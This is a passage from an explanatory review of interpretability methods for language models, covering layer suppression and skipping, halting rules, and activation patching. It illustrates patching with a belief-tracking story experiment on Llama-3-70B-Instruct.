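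In another test, Nishikawa and colleagues suppressed attention updates for every token except the last and measured the next-token predictions at earlier positions. These predictions generally changed less when the suppression began later, but the pattern differed between the words "recognition" and "symbolic" in the same sentence. They suggest that attention mainly combines information across the text and sets a direction, and that the MLPs then refine the prediction at each token.

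That division of labour is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only two prompts, both unfinished sentences of ordinary prose. The next word in such a sentence may depend mostly on grammar and nearby words, which would make late attention look unimportant. But Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct could hardly solve maths problems when He and colleagues stopped the last third of its layers from attending to the prompt, so late attention is essential when the model has to keep using information from the question.

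The method may also exaggerate the importance of the MLPs. Suppression sets their updates to zero, which causes more disruption if those updates are larger or contain more of a constant component that later layers depend on. Nishikawa and colleagues acknowledge that suppression can produce states unlike those the model normally produces, and that they did not compare it with replacing updates by their average. Another complication is that Pythia's attention and MLP parts work in parallel from the same state. In Llama and Qwen, the MLP receives the state after attention has changed it, so suppressing attention would also change the input of the MLP in the same layer.

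The balance between attention and MLPs also varies between layers, as Nepal and colleagues found at the critical layers of Llama and Qwen. Testing the two separately is therefore useful even without a general rule.

### What usage patterns do establish

If a 32-layer model gives the same answers to a set of questions with eight layers skipped, then it needs at most 24 layers, and possibly fewer, for those questions and that way of skipping. This limit may not hold for written answers or longer problems. If an experimenter chose which layers to skip by searching for a combination that gave right answers, they also have to test that combination on new questions to rule out luck.

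If skipping one layer changes an answer while all the other layers run, the model needs that layer's update to give the original answer. The result doesn't show whether the model needs the information in the update or only needs some update to keep the hidden state close to what later layers usually receive. If replacing the update with its average across inputs changes the answer just as much, the layer supplies something specific to the input, but the test doesn't show what.

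A halting rule applied to a normal run sets neither limit, because it removes nothing from the model. Shemiranifar's rule also measures vector length, which normalisation removes from the input to later layers. Its pattern can still suggest which layers to study, such as those where usage changes sharply between two kinds of token.

### Finding out what a layer carries

Activation patching can show what information a layer carries, because it swaps information between two runs instead of deleting it. The family-story experiments used it to locate relations at different depths. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) designed their prompts so that the model would give a different answer for each possible content of a state.

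They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, short stories about two people and two drinks. In simplified form, the pair of stories looks like this:

| | Drink mentioned first | Drink mentioned second | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | Bob fills a bottle with beer | Carla fills a cup with coffee | What does Carla believe is in the cup? | Coffee |
| Other story | Carla fills a cup with tea | Bob fills a bottle with water | What does Carla believe is in the cup? | Tea |

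The experimenter runs the model on both stories, then runs it on the original again, but replaces the last prompt token's state at one layer with its state from the other story. The rest of the run continues normally, with access to the original story.

If the patched state holds the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If it holds only a pointer, such as "the drink mentioned first", later layers should look up that position in the original story and output "beer". Since "beer" isn't the right answer to either story, that output would be good evidence of a pointer. If the state holds nothing relevant yet, the answer should remain "coffee".

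In tests on 80 such pairs, patching between layers 34 and 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", while patching after layer 56 changed it to "tea". So the last token first carries a pointer to the drink, which the model uses to retrieve the drink's name between layers 52 and 56.

Skipping layers couldn't have shown that layer 40 works with a pointer while layer 54 helps to fetch a word, because removing either one might simply produce a wrong answer. A logit lens wouldn't find the name of a drink at layer 40, because the state there contains a position in the story.

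Patching also has limits. Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model answered correctly, and their conclusion depends on having thought of the pointer in advance, because without that idea they couldn't have interpreted "beer". A patched state is one the model really produced, but it can be a poor match for the rest of the run. Replacing a whole state shows what information has accumulated by that depth, but not which layer added it.

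An experimenter can find that out by exchanging layer updates instead of states. Under Shemiranifar's rule, layers 4 to 17 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rarely count as used. If the model can answer questions about stories like these, the experimenter could replace those layers' updates at every token with their updates from the other story. If the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer" or "tea", that would show that these layers carry information that determines the answer. If it stayed "coffee", the experimenter would still have to check whether later layers had made up for the change.
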